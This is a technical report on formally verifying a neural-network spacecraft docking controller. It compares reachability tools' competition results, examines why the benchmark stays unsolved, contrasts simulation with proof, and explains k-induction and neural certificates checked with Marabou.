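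A policy that brakes firmly will command much more than this somewhere in the initial set. Suppose it gives an outward thrust of 0.1 newtons per axis to deputies approaching too fast. A range-only tool that processes the initial set in one piece would also apply that thrust to the deputy already moving outwards at top speed. It would then report a possible violation within the first second, and the proof would fail even though this braking makes the policy safe.

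Real tools do better than the single-axis example suggests. JuliaReach can verify a version of the benchmark with the starting velocities halved. The highest starting speed in that version is about 0.198 m/s, so the top speed in the computed set can't have much more than doubled over the 40 seconds. Either the policy responds more gently than −3v newtons, or JuliaReach's sets keep more of the dependence of thrust on velocity than a pure range would.

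### How much of the link each tool keeps

Wang and colleagues divide the tools into two groups. CORA, JuliaReach and NNV bound ranges by computing one set for the thrust and another for the state. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 bound functions by computing an approximate formula from the initial state to the current one. Thrust and velocity are both functions of the same initial state, so the formula preserves the relationship between them: a deputy that starts fast also brakes hard.

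To measure the difference, the team built a baseline that passes only ranges between α,β-CROWN, which verifies networks in isolation, and Flow*, a Taylor-model tool that handles the motion. The baseline proved none of 29 test cases and disproved two, while POLAR-Express settled all 29. The baseline's bounds on the network alone can be fairly tight, so most of the precision is lost by passing only ranges between the two tools.

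The table shows how each tool works and how many cases it settled by proof or disproof. The counts come from Wang and colleagues' published results and leave out cases that a tool didn't attempt.

| Tool | Sets for the network | Sets for the motion | Link from state to thrust | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Star sets | CORA's methods, for nonlinear motion | Mostly lost | 0 of 29 |
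| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | Partly lost in each conversion | 18 of 28 |
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | Kept through shared factors | 25 of 28 |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | Taylor models | Kept as a function of the initial state | 13 of 17 |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | Taylor models | Kept as a function of the initial state | 29 of 29 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | Kept through linear functions | Not tested |
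| immrax | Linear bounds | Intervals or polytopes | Kept in part through linear functions | Not tested |

One weakness of the comparison is that POLAR-Express's developers ran it and chose the settings for the rival tools. They also found that CORA's sets failed to contain simulated quadrotor trajectories, and that its results on another problem disagreed with the other tools' results. A proof from a tool with such a fault could not be trusted, so CORA's 25 may be too high.

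CORA also fits poorly into the range-only group. Kochdumper and colleagues combine the set of states with the set of thrusts using a formula that keeps their shared factors, so a velocity of 0.28α and a thrust of −0.84α still cancel in the next step. Wang and colleagues make the narrower point that these factors aren't the coordinates of the initial state, so the set doesn't describe a function of where the deputy started. The shared factors are still enough to capture how braking cancels speed. CORA loses the link between velocity and thrust more gradually, through the approximation errors of hundreds of neurons and the simplification of sets that have grown too large.

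JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the motion and zonotopes for the network, and it loses dependency information when it converts between them in every control cycle. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) warns that this loss "quickly renders the result useless" and proposes a zonotope with a fixed structure that preserves more of the Taylor model. Kochdumper and colleagues still name lost dependencies as JuliaReach's main bottleneck.

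*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, avoids the conversion by using Taylor models throughout. It adds two techniques to limit the growth of the remainder, one of which is shrink wrapping, which absorbs the remainder interval into the polynomial part. The tool handles only smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, so it has fewer test cases in the table.

CROWN-Reach entered the competition after this comparison. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it combines CROWN's linear bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models. The baseline that proved nothing also combined CROWN and Flow*, but CROWN-Reach passes linear functions between them instead of ranges. This makes it more similar to POLAR-Express than to NNV, although a linear function can't closely approximate a strongly curved policy over a wide set.

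The remaining competitor, immrax, turns the problem into a simulation of a larger system. In its simplest form, the larger system has two variables for each state variable, a lower and an upper bound, and one simulated trajectory encloses all trajectories of the original system. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax verified the competition's cruise-control problem in 0.12 seconds, while CORA needed about three seconds. For problems where the boxes formed by these bounds are too loose, immrax has a second method that uses polytopes, sets with flat faces.

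However, immrax models the network as updating its command continuously, instead of holding each command until the next reading (sample-and-hold), and this can change the verdict. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the single pendulum, but immrax found a violation because the pendulum doesn't reach its target region in time under continuous feedback. For a docking policy that brakes gently, the two versions would behave similarly. A thrust of −3v newtons leaves 75% of the velocity after one second with sampling and 78% with continuous feedback (arithmetic). If the policy reacted more than eight times as strongly, the sampled system would overshoot further with every reading until the thrusters reached their limit, but the continuous system would settle smoothly. A proof that assumes continuous feedback could therefore miss a fault in the sampled system.

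### Splitting the initial set

All of these methods lose less precision on small sets. Over a short range, tanh is nearly straight, the policy's thrust varies little, and pairing a state with the wrong thrust adds less error. A tool can therefore cut the initial set into boxes and analyse each one separately. The analyses can run in parallel, and if every box is safe, so is the whole set.

The number of boxes grows quickly with dimension. The docking problem's initial set has four dimensions, so cutting each side in half gives 16 boxes, and cutting each side into ten gives 10,000. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach split another four-dimensional problem, a cart with a rotating weight, into 240 boxes and took 66 seconds. CROWN-Reach used 12 boxes and took three seconds for the same problem on the same hardware. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes and took nearly an hour.

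Each box still grows after splitting. In the single-axis example, the computed range grew by 25% in the first second. At that rate, halving a box's width offsets only about three seconds of growth, and halving all four sides produces sixteen times as many boxes. To be no wider than the original box after 40 seconds, a box would have to start about 7,500 times narrower. Covering just the two velocity components would then take about 7,500 squared, or over 50 million, boxes. Splitting works well when the sets grow slowly, so it can complement a method that preserves dependencies but can't replace it.

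A tool can reduce computation by splitting the initial set only where it helps. On the docking problem, fewer than 3% of the starting velocities have a speed above 0.35 m/s (arithmetic), and the speed limit is above 0.4 m/s everywhere in the initial set, so starts near the velocity corners need the finest boxes, at least in the first seconds. CROWN-Reach uses branch and bound, which splits the set to tighten its bounds. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) proposes keeping the same symbols for the initial state all the way around the control loop, so that the tool can use them to decide how to partition the initial set.

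### Checking a curved speed limit

Most properties in the competition are linear, such as keeping a coordinate below some value. These are easy to check. Over a zonotope, the largest value of a linear expression $a \cdot s$ is

$$a \cdot c + \sum_j |a \cdot g_j|$$

The docking rule compares the speed with the distance from the chief. Each is the square root of a sum of squares, so no single linear expression can represent the rule.

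The box test that JuliaReach uses is sound, but it discards any connection between speed and position. This loses no information at the start, since the initial set is itself a box. Later, deputies that moved outwards are further away and have a higher speed limit than those that moved inwards, but the test compares the speed of the first group with the limit of the second. After 40 seconds at 0.396 m/s from the nearest corner, the limits for the two directions differ by about 0.065 m/s (arithmetic), nearly nine times the initial margin. The test can still succeed, but only if the policy has slowed the fastest deputies enough by then.

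Wang and colleagues use a different formulation for their docking example, which has a smaller network and a smaller initial set. They add the speed limit as a fifth state variable that changes as the deputy moves, so the Taylor models can represent how the limit depends on the starting point. Their printed equation for the limit's rate of change divides by the speed limit where it should divide by the distance. This is probably a misprint, because the printed version would make the limit fall to zero within seconds.

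A tool could also replace the rule with stricter linear conditions. The speed is below a given value whenever the velocity lies inside a regular polygon inscribed in the circle of that radius. With 32 sides, the polygon is at most 0.5% too strict, or about 0.002 m/s at the nearest corner. The distance from the chief is at least as large as its component along any fixed direction, which gives a linear lower bound on the speed limit. The tool could then check 32 linear conditions directly on a zonotope and keep the connection between speed and position. These stricter conditions would use up about a quarter of the margin at the tightest corner, so the rest of the analysis would have to be correspondingly more precise.

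## What the tools have proved since 2022, and why the benchmark is still open

The docking benchmark appeared in all five rounds of the competition from 2022 to 2026. No tool proved the policy safe for the full initial set, and none found a violation. The table gives each tool's result and, where reported, its running time. "Small box" means starting positions between 87 and 89 metres on both axes, with velocities within 0.01 m/s. "Half-speed set" means the benchmark's full range of positions, with velocities within 0.14 m/s instead of 0.28. A dash means the tool did not compete that year.

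| Tool | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Unknown | Unknown (74 s) | Unknown (80 s) | Unknown (100 s) | Unknown (95 s) |
| JuliaReach | Proved small box | Proved small box (0.5 s) | Proved half-speed set (4 s) | Proved half-speed set (4 s) | Proved half-speed set (7 s) |
| NNV | Unable to verify | Unable to verify | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| POLAR | No violation in four corner cells (57 s each) | – | – | – | – |
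| GoTube | – | – | Half-width set at 90% confidence (54 s) | – | – |
| CROWN-Reach | – | – | No docking result | No docking result | No docking result |
| immrax | – | – | – | No docking result | No docking result |

*ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2023) lists running times for 13 test cases, and docking is the only one that no tool settled. By 2026 one other problem was also unsettled, a newer one called CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. CORA can prove CartPole only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its width.

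Some of the published verdicts are easy to misread. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2024) gives GoTube a tick for docking on the full initial set, but marks the result "trajectories only". GoTube had enclosed the spacecraft's motion without showing that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit. The same report lists NNV's docking verdict as unknown after 0.000 seconds, which suggests that the submitted code recorded the verdict without attempting the analysis.

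JuliaReach's half-speed proof has a tick in the 2024 table, but the same proof has a question mark in the next two tables. CORA's partial CartPole result still has a tick, with an asterisk, although it covers only about 2.6% of that problem's initial set by volume (calculated for this report).

### How much of the initial set the proofs cover

The initial set is 36 metres wide in each position and 0.56 m/s wide in each velocity. A smaller set that is w metres wide in each position and q m/s wide in each velocity therefore covers this fraction of its volume:

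$$\left(\frac{w}{36}\right)^2\left(\frac{q}{0.56}\right)^2$$

For the small box, w is 2 and q is 0.02, which gives about 1/254,000. For the half-speed set, w is 36 and q is 0.28, which gives exactly 1/4. JuliaReach's coverage thus grew more than 60,000-fold between the 2023 and 2024 reports.

More careful computation doesn't explain the jump, because JuliaReach's settings for the spacecraft's motion became much coarser in 2024. The error tolerance rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.5, and the order of the expansion in time fell from five to three. Since the motion is linear, it probably never needed the finer settings. The small box may also have been chosen out of caution, without anyone trying a larger one. Likewise, 0.14 is exactly half of 0.28, so it looks more like a convenient trial value than the largest velocity range JuliaReach can handle.

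GoTube's result adds nothing to this coverage. The tool is statistical, so its results hold only at a chosen confidence level, and the organisers warn that comparing it with the other tools may not be fair. GoTube's half-width set has half the radius of the original. If that applies to all four ranges, the set contains positions from 79 to 97 metres and velocities within 0.14 m/s, about 6% of the original volume. It then lies entirely inside the half-speed set, which JuliaReach proved safe outright the same year in less than a tenth of the time.

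In 2022, POLAR, the forerunner of POLAR-Express, analysed four small cells at corners of the initial set and found no violation. If these runs count as proofs, they cover about 0.025% of the set's volume, about 64 times as much as JuliaReach's small box that year. About 15,900 such cells would fill the initial set. At an average of 57.4 seconds each, analysing them one after another would take about ten and a half days.

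The runs are independent, so they could be done in parallel. The competition's server has a 64-core processor, and if each run needed one core and kept the same speed, the whole job would take about four hours (arithmetic). This estimate assumes that the other cells behave like the four at the corners, and any cell that failed would have to be divided further. POLAR has not competed since, and none of the later reports describes a similar attempt with another tool.

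### The proved quarter is the easy quarter

Volume is a poor measure of difficulty here. The highest starting speed in the half-speed set is 0.198 m/s, which is below the speed limit even at the chief. A deputy that started in this set and never fired its thrusters would gain at most about 0.015 m/s from orbital drift in 40 seconds, while the limit around it stayed above 0.38 m/s (arithmetic). A policy that did nothing would therefore pass, and JuliaReach's proof covers no start from which the deputy has to brake.

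JuliaReach's proof that the policy stays within the speed limit still rules out a real danger, since a docking policy is supposed to move towards the chief and may speed up too much. From the nearest corner, at the top speed in this set, full inward thrust on both axes would break the limit in less than two seconds. Even an average inward push of about 0.04 newtons per axis, 4% of full power, would break it within 40 seconds (by calculation).

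On the full initial set, the do-nothing policy fails from only a small region, roughly one part in 100,000 of the set, found by solving the equations of motion without thrust. To fail, the deputy must start within about 13 metres of the nearest corner along each axis, with each velocity component within about 0.025 m/s of its maximum inward value, and even then only some combinations fail. Braking is necessary only in this region, which is a small part of the three quarters that remain unproved.

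For the rest of the unproved starts, the tool has to prove that the policy doesn't make matters worse. This is also hard near the top speeds, because the margin is small whichever way the deputy is moving.

### The docking problem that POLAR-Express settled

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, POLAR-Express settled a docking problem with the same kind of speed rule as the benchmark's. The problem ran for 120 control steps, three times as many as the competition's. This result seems at first to contradict the benchmark's unsolved status.

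The two results are compatible because that problem had a smaller network and a smaller initial set, so its verdict doesn't apply to the competition's policy.

Their experiment still helps explain why the competition's problem is hard. A tool can follow a docking loop for more than 40 steps without losing all precision, so the number of control steps is unlikely to be the cause. The main remaining differences between the two problems are the size of the network, the size of the initial set and the thinness of the margin.

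### Three explanations for the failure

The organisers attribute the difficulty to the speed rule. Sasaki and colleagues describe docking as the only problem in the competition with a nonlinear property, and say its motion and controller are on the "simpler" side. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gave the same explanation in the 2025 report.

JuliaReach's results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Its half-speed proof uses a crude box test to check the same nonlinear rule over the whole range of positions. The rule becomes a problem only when the computed set is already too large for the available margin. A tool that accepts only linear properties could instead use the 32 stricter linear conditions described earlier.

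The organisers' explanation fits the missing results better. CROWN-Reach's tables have never included a docking verdict, although they do include failures, with CartPole marked unknown in all three years. Its developers therefore probably never ran the docking problem, perhaps because their software had no convenient way to express the rule. The competition distributes its properties as plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format would make it easier for new tools to enter. In 2023, competitors also found that some software did not support the scaling steps built into the network file.

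CORA's developers instead blame the explosion of the computed set. CORA can compute this set without using the property, so the explosion happens before the speed rule is applied. Their plot of the x coordinate has an axis from −50 to 200 metres, but a deputy that obeys the speed limit can move only about 21 metres in 40 seconds. From these starting positions, its x coordinate must therefore stay between about 49 and 127 metres (arithmetic).

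If CORA's set extends well beyond that range, as the axis suggests, it must include trajectories that break the limit by a wide margin, and no method of checking the rule could succeed. The axis is also close to the range of roughly −10 to 187 metres calculated earlier from the thrust limit alone.

CORA has made little progress on the docking benchmark, and all four reports since 2023 contain the same description of the failure. It has improved on other benchmarks. Its time for the quadrotor fell from 358 seconds in 2023 to 33 seconds in 2026, and in 2025 it verified the harder of two navigation controllers for the first time, by repeatedly splitting the initial set.

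The size of the network may be part of the reason. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables as the docking problem and runs for 50 control steps, yet both CORA and CROWN-Reach can verify it. The docking network has more than seven times as many weights as the quadrotor's, which leaves more room for approximation errors. The organisers call the docking controller simple, which is fair compared with neural networks in general but less convincing compared with the quadrotor's network.

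A third explanation is that the margin at the nearest corner is only 0.007 m/s. That margin applies from the first second, before errors have built up, so even a set that grew slowly could fail. This fits JuliaReach's result, since it succeeds when the margin is 0.205 m/s. It can't explain CORA's failure, because CORA's set is tens of metres too wide and would fail even with a much larger margin.

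The cause therefore seems to differ by tool. Growth of the computed set is enough to explain CORA's result. For JuliaReach, the thin margin is the more likely obstacle, although its set must also grow somewhat. The nonlinear rule makes both problems slightly worse and may have kept some tools from being tried on the benchmark.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The half-speed result can't settle the matter for JuliaReach, because halving the velocities does more than raise the margin from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s. It also makes the initial set smaller, so the errors have less to grow from.

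Raising the constant in the speed limit from 0.2 to 0.4 m/s would change only the margin. The smallest margin in the full initial set would then be 0.207 m/s, almost the same as in the half-speed set. If JuliaReach could prove this version, the main obstacle would be the thin margin; if it still failed, the main obstacle would be the size of the set.

The opposite experiment would keep the half-speed set's size but restore the original thin margin. Cutting the benchmark's square velocity range into quarters gives four squares 0.28 m/s wide, the same width as in the half-speed set. Each includes a starting speed of 0.396 m/s and so has the original margin of 0.007 m/s. At about seven seconds a run, JuliaReach could analyse all four in half a minute, and proving all four safe would solve the benchmark. JuliaReach's developers split several other problems into boxes, so they have probably tried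 something similar here. The reports mention no such attempt, though even a failed one would be informative.

A team could test the organisers' explanation by replacing the speed rule with the 32 linear conditions and changing nothing else. These conditions are stricter than the rule, so a tool that proved them would also solve the original benchmark. CROWN-Reach would be the most interesting tool to try because it has handled larger problems and has no docking result.

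The tools could also report when the check first fails. A failure in the first second or two, near the nearest corner, would suggest that the margin is the cause. If the check passed for 20 seconds and then failed as the set widened, the cause would be the set's growth. Every tool that computes the set step by step already has this information and would only need to print it.

The network's contribution is harder to isolate, because a smaller network is a different policy. A team could train a small network to imitate the large one closely and run both through the same tool. If the set stayed narrow for the small network, that would suggest the number of neurons drives the growth. But the difference could also come from how the two networks respond between training states, so one pair would not be conclusive.

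### What clean simulations add

CORA's and JuliaReach's developers both report that simulations of the docking policy look fine. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the simulations "indicate that the controller is safe", though JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove it. The strength of this evidence depends on how many docking simulations were run, and none of the reports gives that number.

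Suppose that the policy breaks the rule from a fraction p of the initial set, and that each simulation starts at a random point in it. The probability that N simulations all miss the failures is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If p is the chance that a run fails, the probability of seeing no failures in N runs drops to 5% when pN is about 3. N clean runs therefore give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. A hundred clean runs give a bound of 3%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

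The do-nothing policy shows how weak such bounds are on this benchmark. It fails from about one starting state in 100,000, so it would complete 100 random simulations without a failure 99.9% of the time, and 3,000 about 97% of the time. A few thousand simulations without a failure therefore would not distinguish a policy that brakes correctly from one that has not learned to brake. A 95% chance of seeing the do-nothing policy fail would require about 300,000 simulations.

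However, running more simulations takes little compute. One run requires 40 evaluations of the network, or about 2.7 million multiplications. Three billion runs would lower the bound to one in a billion, the aviation standard. At ten trillion multiplications per second, which a modern graphics processor can reach, this works out to about a quarter of an hour, less time than the competition's tools take on some of their proofs.

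Even this bound would not be a proof, because it limits the share of the initial set from which the policy fails but can't show that the share is zero. The bound also depends on how the simulations choose their starting points, whereas a proof holds for every starting state, however often each one occurs. If real missions tended to begin near the fast inward corner, for example because an earlier phase of the approach delivers the deputy there at high speed, the failure rate in flight could be far higher than the rate over the whole set.

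The difference also matters when engineers extend the guarantee beyond 40 seconds. A sampled bound provides no set of final states from which to start the next stretch, so they would have to simulate the longer flight from the beginning.

A simulation can be part of a proof if it comes with a bound on how far nearby trajectories can drift from it. Each run then covers a small region around its starting point, and enough runs cover the whole set of starting points. Computing the bound raises the original difficulty again, because it requires limits on how much the network's thrust can change from one state to another.

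Simulations are more useful for finding violations, but random starting points are a poor choice for this. In the competition's other problems, simulating from the extreme corners of the initial set has often been enough to find one. JuliaReach found the airplane's violation by starting from the highest value in every dimension, and CROWN-Reach found one for a double pendulum in the same way. The docking problem has only 16 corners. Simulating all of them takes a fraction of a second and would reveal the do-nothing policy's violation, because one of them is the start that leaves the least room to brake.

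## Proofs by induction and by certificate

The fastest legal approach from the benchmark's starting states takes about 340 seconds, so a proof that covers 40 seconds can't show that the deputy docks. If the speed limit has to hold for as long as the policy flies the deputy, the proof can't have a time limit. A tool that computes one set of states for each second of flight would normally never finish such a proof.

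It can finish if the set closes on itself. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* certifies safety for all future time if every state so far is safe and the computed set at some step lies inside the set from the step before:

$$X_{k+1} \subseteq X_k$$

The same policy and equations apply at every step, so every later state must also lie inside $X_k$. But while the deputies are still flying towards the chief, each set covers new positions and the condition generally fails. A tool would have to follow the whole approach and keep its sets tight until the deputies arrived, whereas CORA's sets become far too large within 40 steps. Even when the condition holds, it proves only that the policy is safe, not that the deputies will dock.

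Proofs by induction and by certificate instead check one step, or a few, from every state in a region, and a short argument extends the result to all later steps. Errors don't build up over the flight because each check starts from an exactly described region rather than the previous step's over-approximation. The hard part is finding a property, or a function of the state, for which the check succeeds.

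Two studies from 2024, by largely the same team, applied these methods to the planar docking task. Mandal and colleagues used induction in the study where they found the policy steering away from the chief. In the companion study, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained a second network alongside the policy and used it to prove that the policy is safe and that it docks.

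### Induction over several steps

Ordinary induction could prove that the deputy always obeys the speed limit. An engineer would show that the deputy obeys it at the start, and that a deputy within the limit at one reading is still within it at the next. Mandal and colleagues set out this test for the docking policy in the certificate study. The test covers only one second of flight, but it has to succeed from every state within the limit, so one bad command makes it fail, even in a state that the deputy never enters.

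k-induction relaxes the second requirement. Let P(s) mean that the state s obeys the rule. For a chosen number k, the two conditions are

$$\text{start:}\quad s_0 \in X_0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(s_0),\, P(s_1),\, \dots,\, P(s_{k-1})$$

$$\text{step:}\quad P(s_t),\, \dots,\, P(s_{t+k-1}) \;\Rightarrow\; P(s_{t+k})$$

where $X_0$ is the initial set and the states follow one another under the policy. Ordinary induction is the case k = 1. With k = 2, a state from which the policy breaks the rule no longer spoils the proof if no legal state leads to it. Larger values of k exclude more of these unreachable states, but the verifier needs a separate copy of the network for every step.

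Liveness requires a different kind of property. The usual choice is a ranking function, a quantity that can't fall forever and that provably keeps falling until the system reaches its goal. Distance to the chief is the obvious candidate, but the deputy sometimes has to move away first, for example when it starts out moving in the wrong direction. In the induction study, Mandal and colleagues therefore combined two quantities. Let D be the Manhattan distance |x| + |y| and W the corresponding measure of speed, |ẋ| + |ẏ|. For some positive ε, at least one of them has to fall within k steps:

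$$D_{t+k} < D_t - \varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad W_{t+k} < W_t - \varepsilon$$

If this property holds from every state, the deputy must eventually move closer to the chief. If it never did, the first condition would always fail, so W would have to fall by more than ε repeatedly until it became negative, which is impossible. The property therefore rules out a deputy that hovers in one place or drifts away forever.

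The team checked the property for positions within 25 metres of the chief on each axis and velocities within 0.2 m/s. They started with 25 subregions, tried values of k from 1 to 20 in each, and split any subregion where the verifier ran out of time. This produced 71 subregions, and the verifier proved the property in all of them. The median value of k was 3 and the largest was 12. Half of the subregions took less than two seconds each, while the slowest took about 72 minutes. Added together, the 71 proof times come to a little under four hours. Subregions near the chief were the hardest.

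This result is weaker than a proof of docking, as the team acknowledged. A deputy could alternate forever between being two metres away and slow, and one metre away and fast. Each move would reduce either its distance or its speed, so it would satisfy the property without arriving. For future work, the team proposed a second property requiring that the deputy, once it starts moving towards the chief, get at least ε closer within some number of steps.

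Read literally, the second property doesn't rule out the alternating deputy either, because the deputy gets a full metre closer on every inward leg. A complete proof would also have to show that the deputy doesn't later move back out and undo this progress.

The proof also covers only a limited region, which the deputy may leave. At 25 metres from the chief the speed limit is about 0.25 m/s, so the property allows the deputy to fly along one axis faster than the 0.2 m/s that the team checked.

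### Why the original policy resisted proof

The team first tried induction on the original policy, which has two layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions the tool found counterexamples for every value of k they tried.

In the certificate study, Mandal and colleagues note that trained policies often steer the deputy to the chief along a spiral, which makes it hard to find a property that holds at every step. For example, a deputy that circles the chief at a constant radius, from a point on one axis to the diagonal, increases its Manhattan distance by 41% without getting further away. On an inward spiral, the Manhattan distance can therefore rise while the true distance falls. The counterexamples clustered in cone-shaped regions where the deputy was already close to the chief on one axis.

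To avoid this problem, Mandal and colleagues tried polar coordinates, in which the true distance is a state variable. They trained a network that takes polar inputs, and in simulation it behaved much like the original. But the equations of motion, which are linear in x and y, become highly nonlinear in polar form. When the team tried to enclose these equations with linear bounds, the resulting expressions were too complex to verify, and they went back to x and y.

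They then changed the training. Besides the changes described earlier (ReLU in place of tanh, starts within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150, and two fewer inputs), they reduced each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20. They also halved the radius of the docking circle used in training to 0.25 metres, so that the policy would aim well inside the region they meant to verify.

The last change was to the reward for getting closer. If d is the Manhattan distance, the new reward for one step is

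$$2\left(2^{-d_t/5} - 2^{-d_{t-1}/5}\right) + 2\left(2^{-d_t/0.5} - 2^{-d_{t-1}/0.5}\right)$$

with distances in metres. The first part rewards progress over several metres, and the second adds a strong incentive in the last half metre. Any step that increases the Manhattan distance costs reward, so the policy learns to avoid the motion that broke the induction. From the starting state where the original policy had wandered off, the retrained policy flew almost directly to the chief.

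The resulting network has about 520 weights, less than a hundredth of the competition network's 68,000 (calculated). It is a new policy for an easier task, so the proofs don't apply to the original policy.

### What a certificate has to satisfy

A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state. In the docking study, V is a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. Let s′ be the state one step after s under the policy, $X_I$ the set of starting states, $X_U$ the unsafe states and $X_G$ the goal states.

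A certificate for safety alone, or barrier certificate, needs two thresholds, α and β, with α greater than β:

$$V(s) \le \beta \quad\text{for every } s \in X_I$$

$$V(s) \ge \alpha \quad\text{for every } s \in X_U$$

$$V(s) \le \beta \;\Rightarrow\; V(s') \le \beta$$

The first condition places every starting state in the region where V is at most β. The second keeps every forbidden state out of that region, and the third prevents the policy from steering the deputy out of it. Together they rule out any violation at a reading, however long the flight lasts, but the deputy could still stay in the region and never dock.

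A certificate for liveness alone needs a lower bound ψ and a minimum decrease ε greater than zero:

$$V(s) \ge \psi \quad\text{for every } s$$

$$V(s) - V(s') \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } s \notin X_G$$

The second condition rules out hovering and closed orbits, because a deputy that returned to an earlier state would need a lower V than it had there before. The lower bound rules out flying away forever while V keeps falling. The decrease has to be fixed because a quantity that falls by ever smaller amounts can fall forever without reaching the lower bound. The deputy can meet these conditions and still break the speed limit on the way.

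The docking study combines the two in a reach-while-avoid certificate:

$$V(s) \le \beta \quad\text{for every } s \in X_I$$

$$V(s) \le \beta \;\Rightarrow\; V(s) - V(s') \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } s \notin X_G$$

$$V(s) \ge \alpha \quad\text{for every } s \in X_U$$

A deputy that starts with V at most β must lower V by at least ε at every step until it reaches a goal state. It can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because V would have to rise to α. Since V also has a lower bound ψ, Mandal and colleagues deduce that the deputy reaches the goal within (β − ψ)/ε steps. The guarantee covers every state with V at most β, which usually includes many states outside $X_I$.

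The single-axis deputy from the discussion of dependency loss has a certificate simple enough to check by hand. The deputy's policy removes a quarter of its velocity v each second. Suppose the deputy starts with a speed of at most 0.28 m/s, speeds of 0.3 m/s and above are unsafe, and the goal is a speed of at most 0.01 m/s. Take V = |v|, β = 0.28 and α = 0.3. Outside the goal, V falls by more than 0.0025 per step, so ε can be 0.0025 and all three conditions hold. The certificate guarantees that the deputy reaches the goal within 112 steps, although it needs at most 12 (arithmetic).

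The guaranteed time is much looser for the docking network. The study sets β to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁷. If the lowest value of V is −10, the value the study assigns to goal states, the certificate guarantees docking within 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. In simulation, most of the networks the team tried docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The certificate therefore shows that the deputy will dock but gives no useful deadline.

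### Training, checking and retraining

The team trains the policy and the certificate together. The policy first learns to dock by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training then continues with a loss that measures how far the two networks are from satisfying the conditions at sampled states. For the starting states it averages

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta_1 + V(s) - \beta\big)$$

and for the states where V should fall it averages

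$$\max\big(0,\; \delta_2 + \varepsilon + V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

The small constants δ₁ and δ₂ make the training conditions stricter than the proof requires. In the study, the training target is for V to fall by at least 10⁻⁴ per step, a thousand times the decrease that the verifier later checks. This leaves some slack for states between the samples. The team gives the second term ten times the weight of the first because the decrease is much harder to achieve.

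The first term also penalises certificates that exceed β everywhere, because it requires low values at the starting states. Such a certificate would satisfy the decrease condition, which applies only where V is at most β, without guaranteeing anything.

A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at every sampled state, but it doesn't prove that they hold in between. The team then uses Marabou, a neural-network verifier, to look for a state that breaks a condition. If Marabou finds one, they sample points around it, add them to the training data and retrain with a smaller learning rate. They add a neighbourhood instead of a single point so that the networks don't just memorise the correction. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no counterexample exists, or after 12 hours. Success isn't guaranteed, because correcting one region can break the conditions in another.

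In the earliest experiments, this loop rarely finished. The team improved it by filtering, which fixes V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions and uses the network only elsewhere. Unsafe states get 1.2, which is above α, so the third condition holds automatically. Goal states get −10, so a step that ends in the goal always counts as a decrease. The verifier then has to check the remaining states where V is at most β. For each one, the next state must be outside the unsafe region and must either lower V by ε or be in the goal.

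The team also chained several certificates. The first policy docks the deputy from a small square around the chief. The second starts from a larger square and only has to bring the deputy into the first one's safe region, where V is at most β. The third has to bring it into the second's safe region, and so on. In flight, a simple rule selects the policy for the deputy's current region and switches to the next policy when the deputy enters that policy's region. The spacecraft must therefore evaluate some of the certificates on board to determine when to switch, a small exception to the rule that offline proofs add no computing load in flight.

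### Turning a docking step into a verifier's question

Marabou checks whether any input to a neural network satisfies a set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. To check a condition, the team gives Marabou its negation, for example that V does not decrease from some state in a region. If Marabou proves that no state satisfies the negation, the condition holds throughout the region. If it finds such a state, either the condition is false or the encoding is too loose.

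Marabou can represent a ReLU network without approximation, but it may have to consider both linear pieces of every neuron's activation function, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For the docking policy, one check of the decrease condition involves one copy of the policy and two of the certificate, with a total of 160 hidden neurons. Following the policy through a typical 50-step approach would involve 2,000 hidden neurons (our calculation).

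The one-second formula for the motion is linear and the hard limit on each thrust is piecewise linear, so neither needs an approximation.

The formula for the x velocity printed in both studies is wrong. It implies that one newton of thrust along the x axis would change the velocity by about 160 m/s in one second, instead of the correct 0.083 m/s (by calculation). This must be a misprint, since no policy could dock under it. But the proofs hold only for the equations given to Marabou, so anyone checking them should use the published code instead of the printed formula.

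The speed limit does need an approximation. In a finer version of the 32 linear conditions described earlier, Mandal and colleagues replace speed and distance with their largest components along N evenly spaced directions:

$$\text{under}(a,b) = \max_{i=1,\dots,N}\left(a\cos\frac{2\pi (i-1)}{N} + b\sin\frac{2\pi (i-1)}{N}\right) \le \sqrt{a^2+b^2}$$

Dividing this by cos(π/N) gives an upper bound, over(a, b). The encoding treats a state as unsafe when

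$$\text{over}(\dot{x},\dot{y}) > 0.2 + 2n\cdot\text{under}(x,y)$$

The approximation overestimates speed and underestimates distance, so it may classify a legal state as unsafe but never an unsafe state as legal. With N = 400, the relative error in each quantity is at most about 0.003%, which makes the rule too strict by less than 0.00001 m/s within 16 metres of the chief (calculated). By symmetry, the verifier needs to check only the 101 directions in one quadrant.

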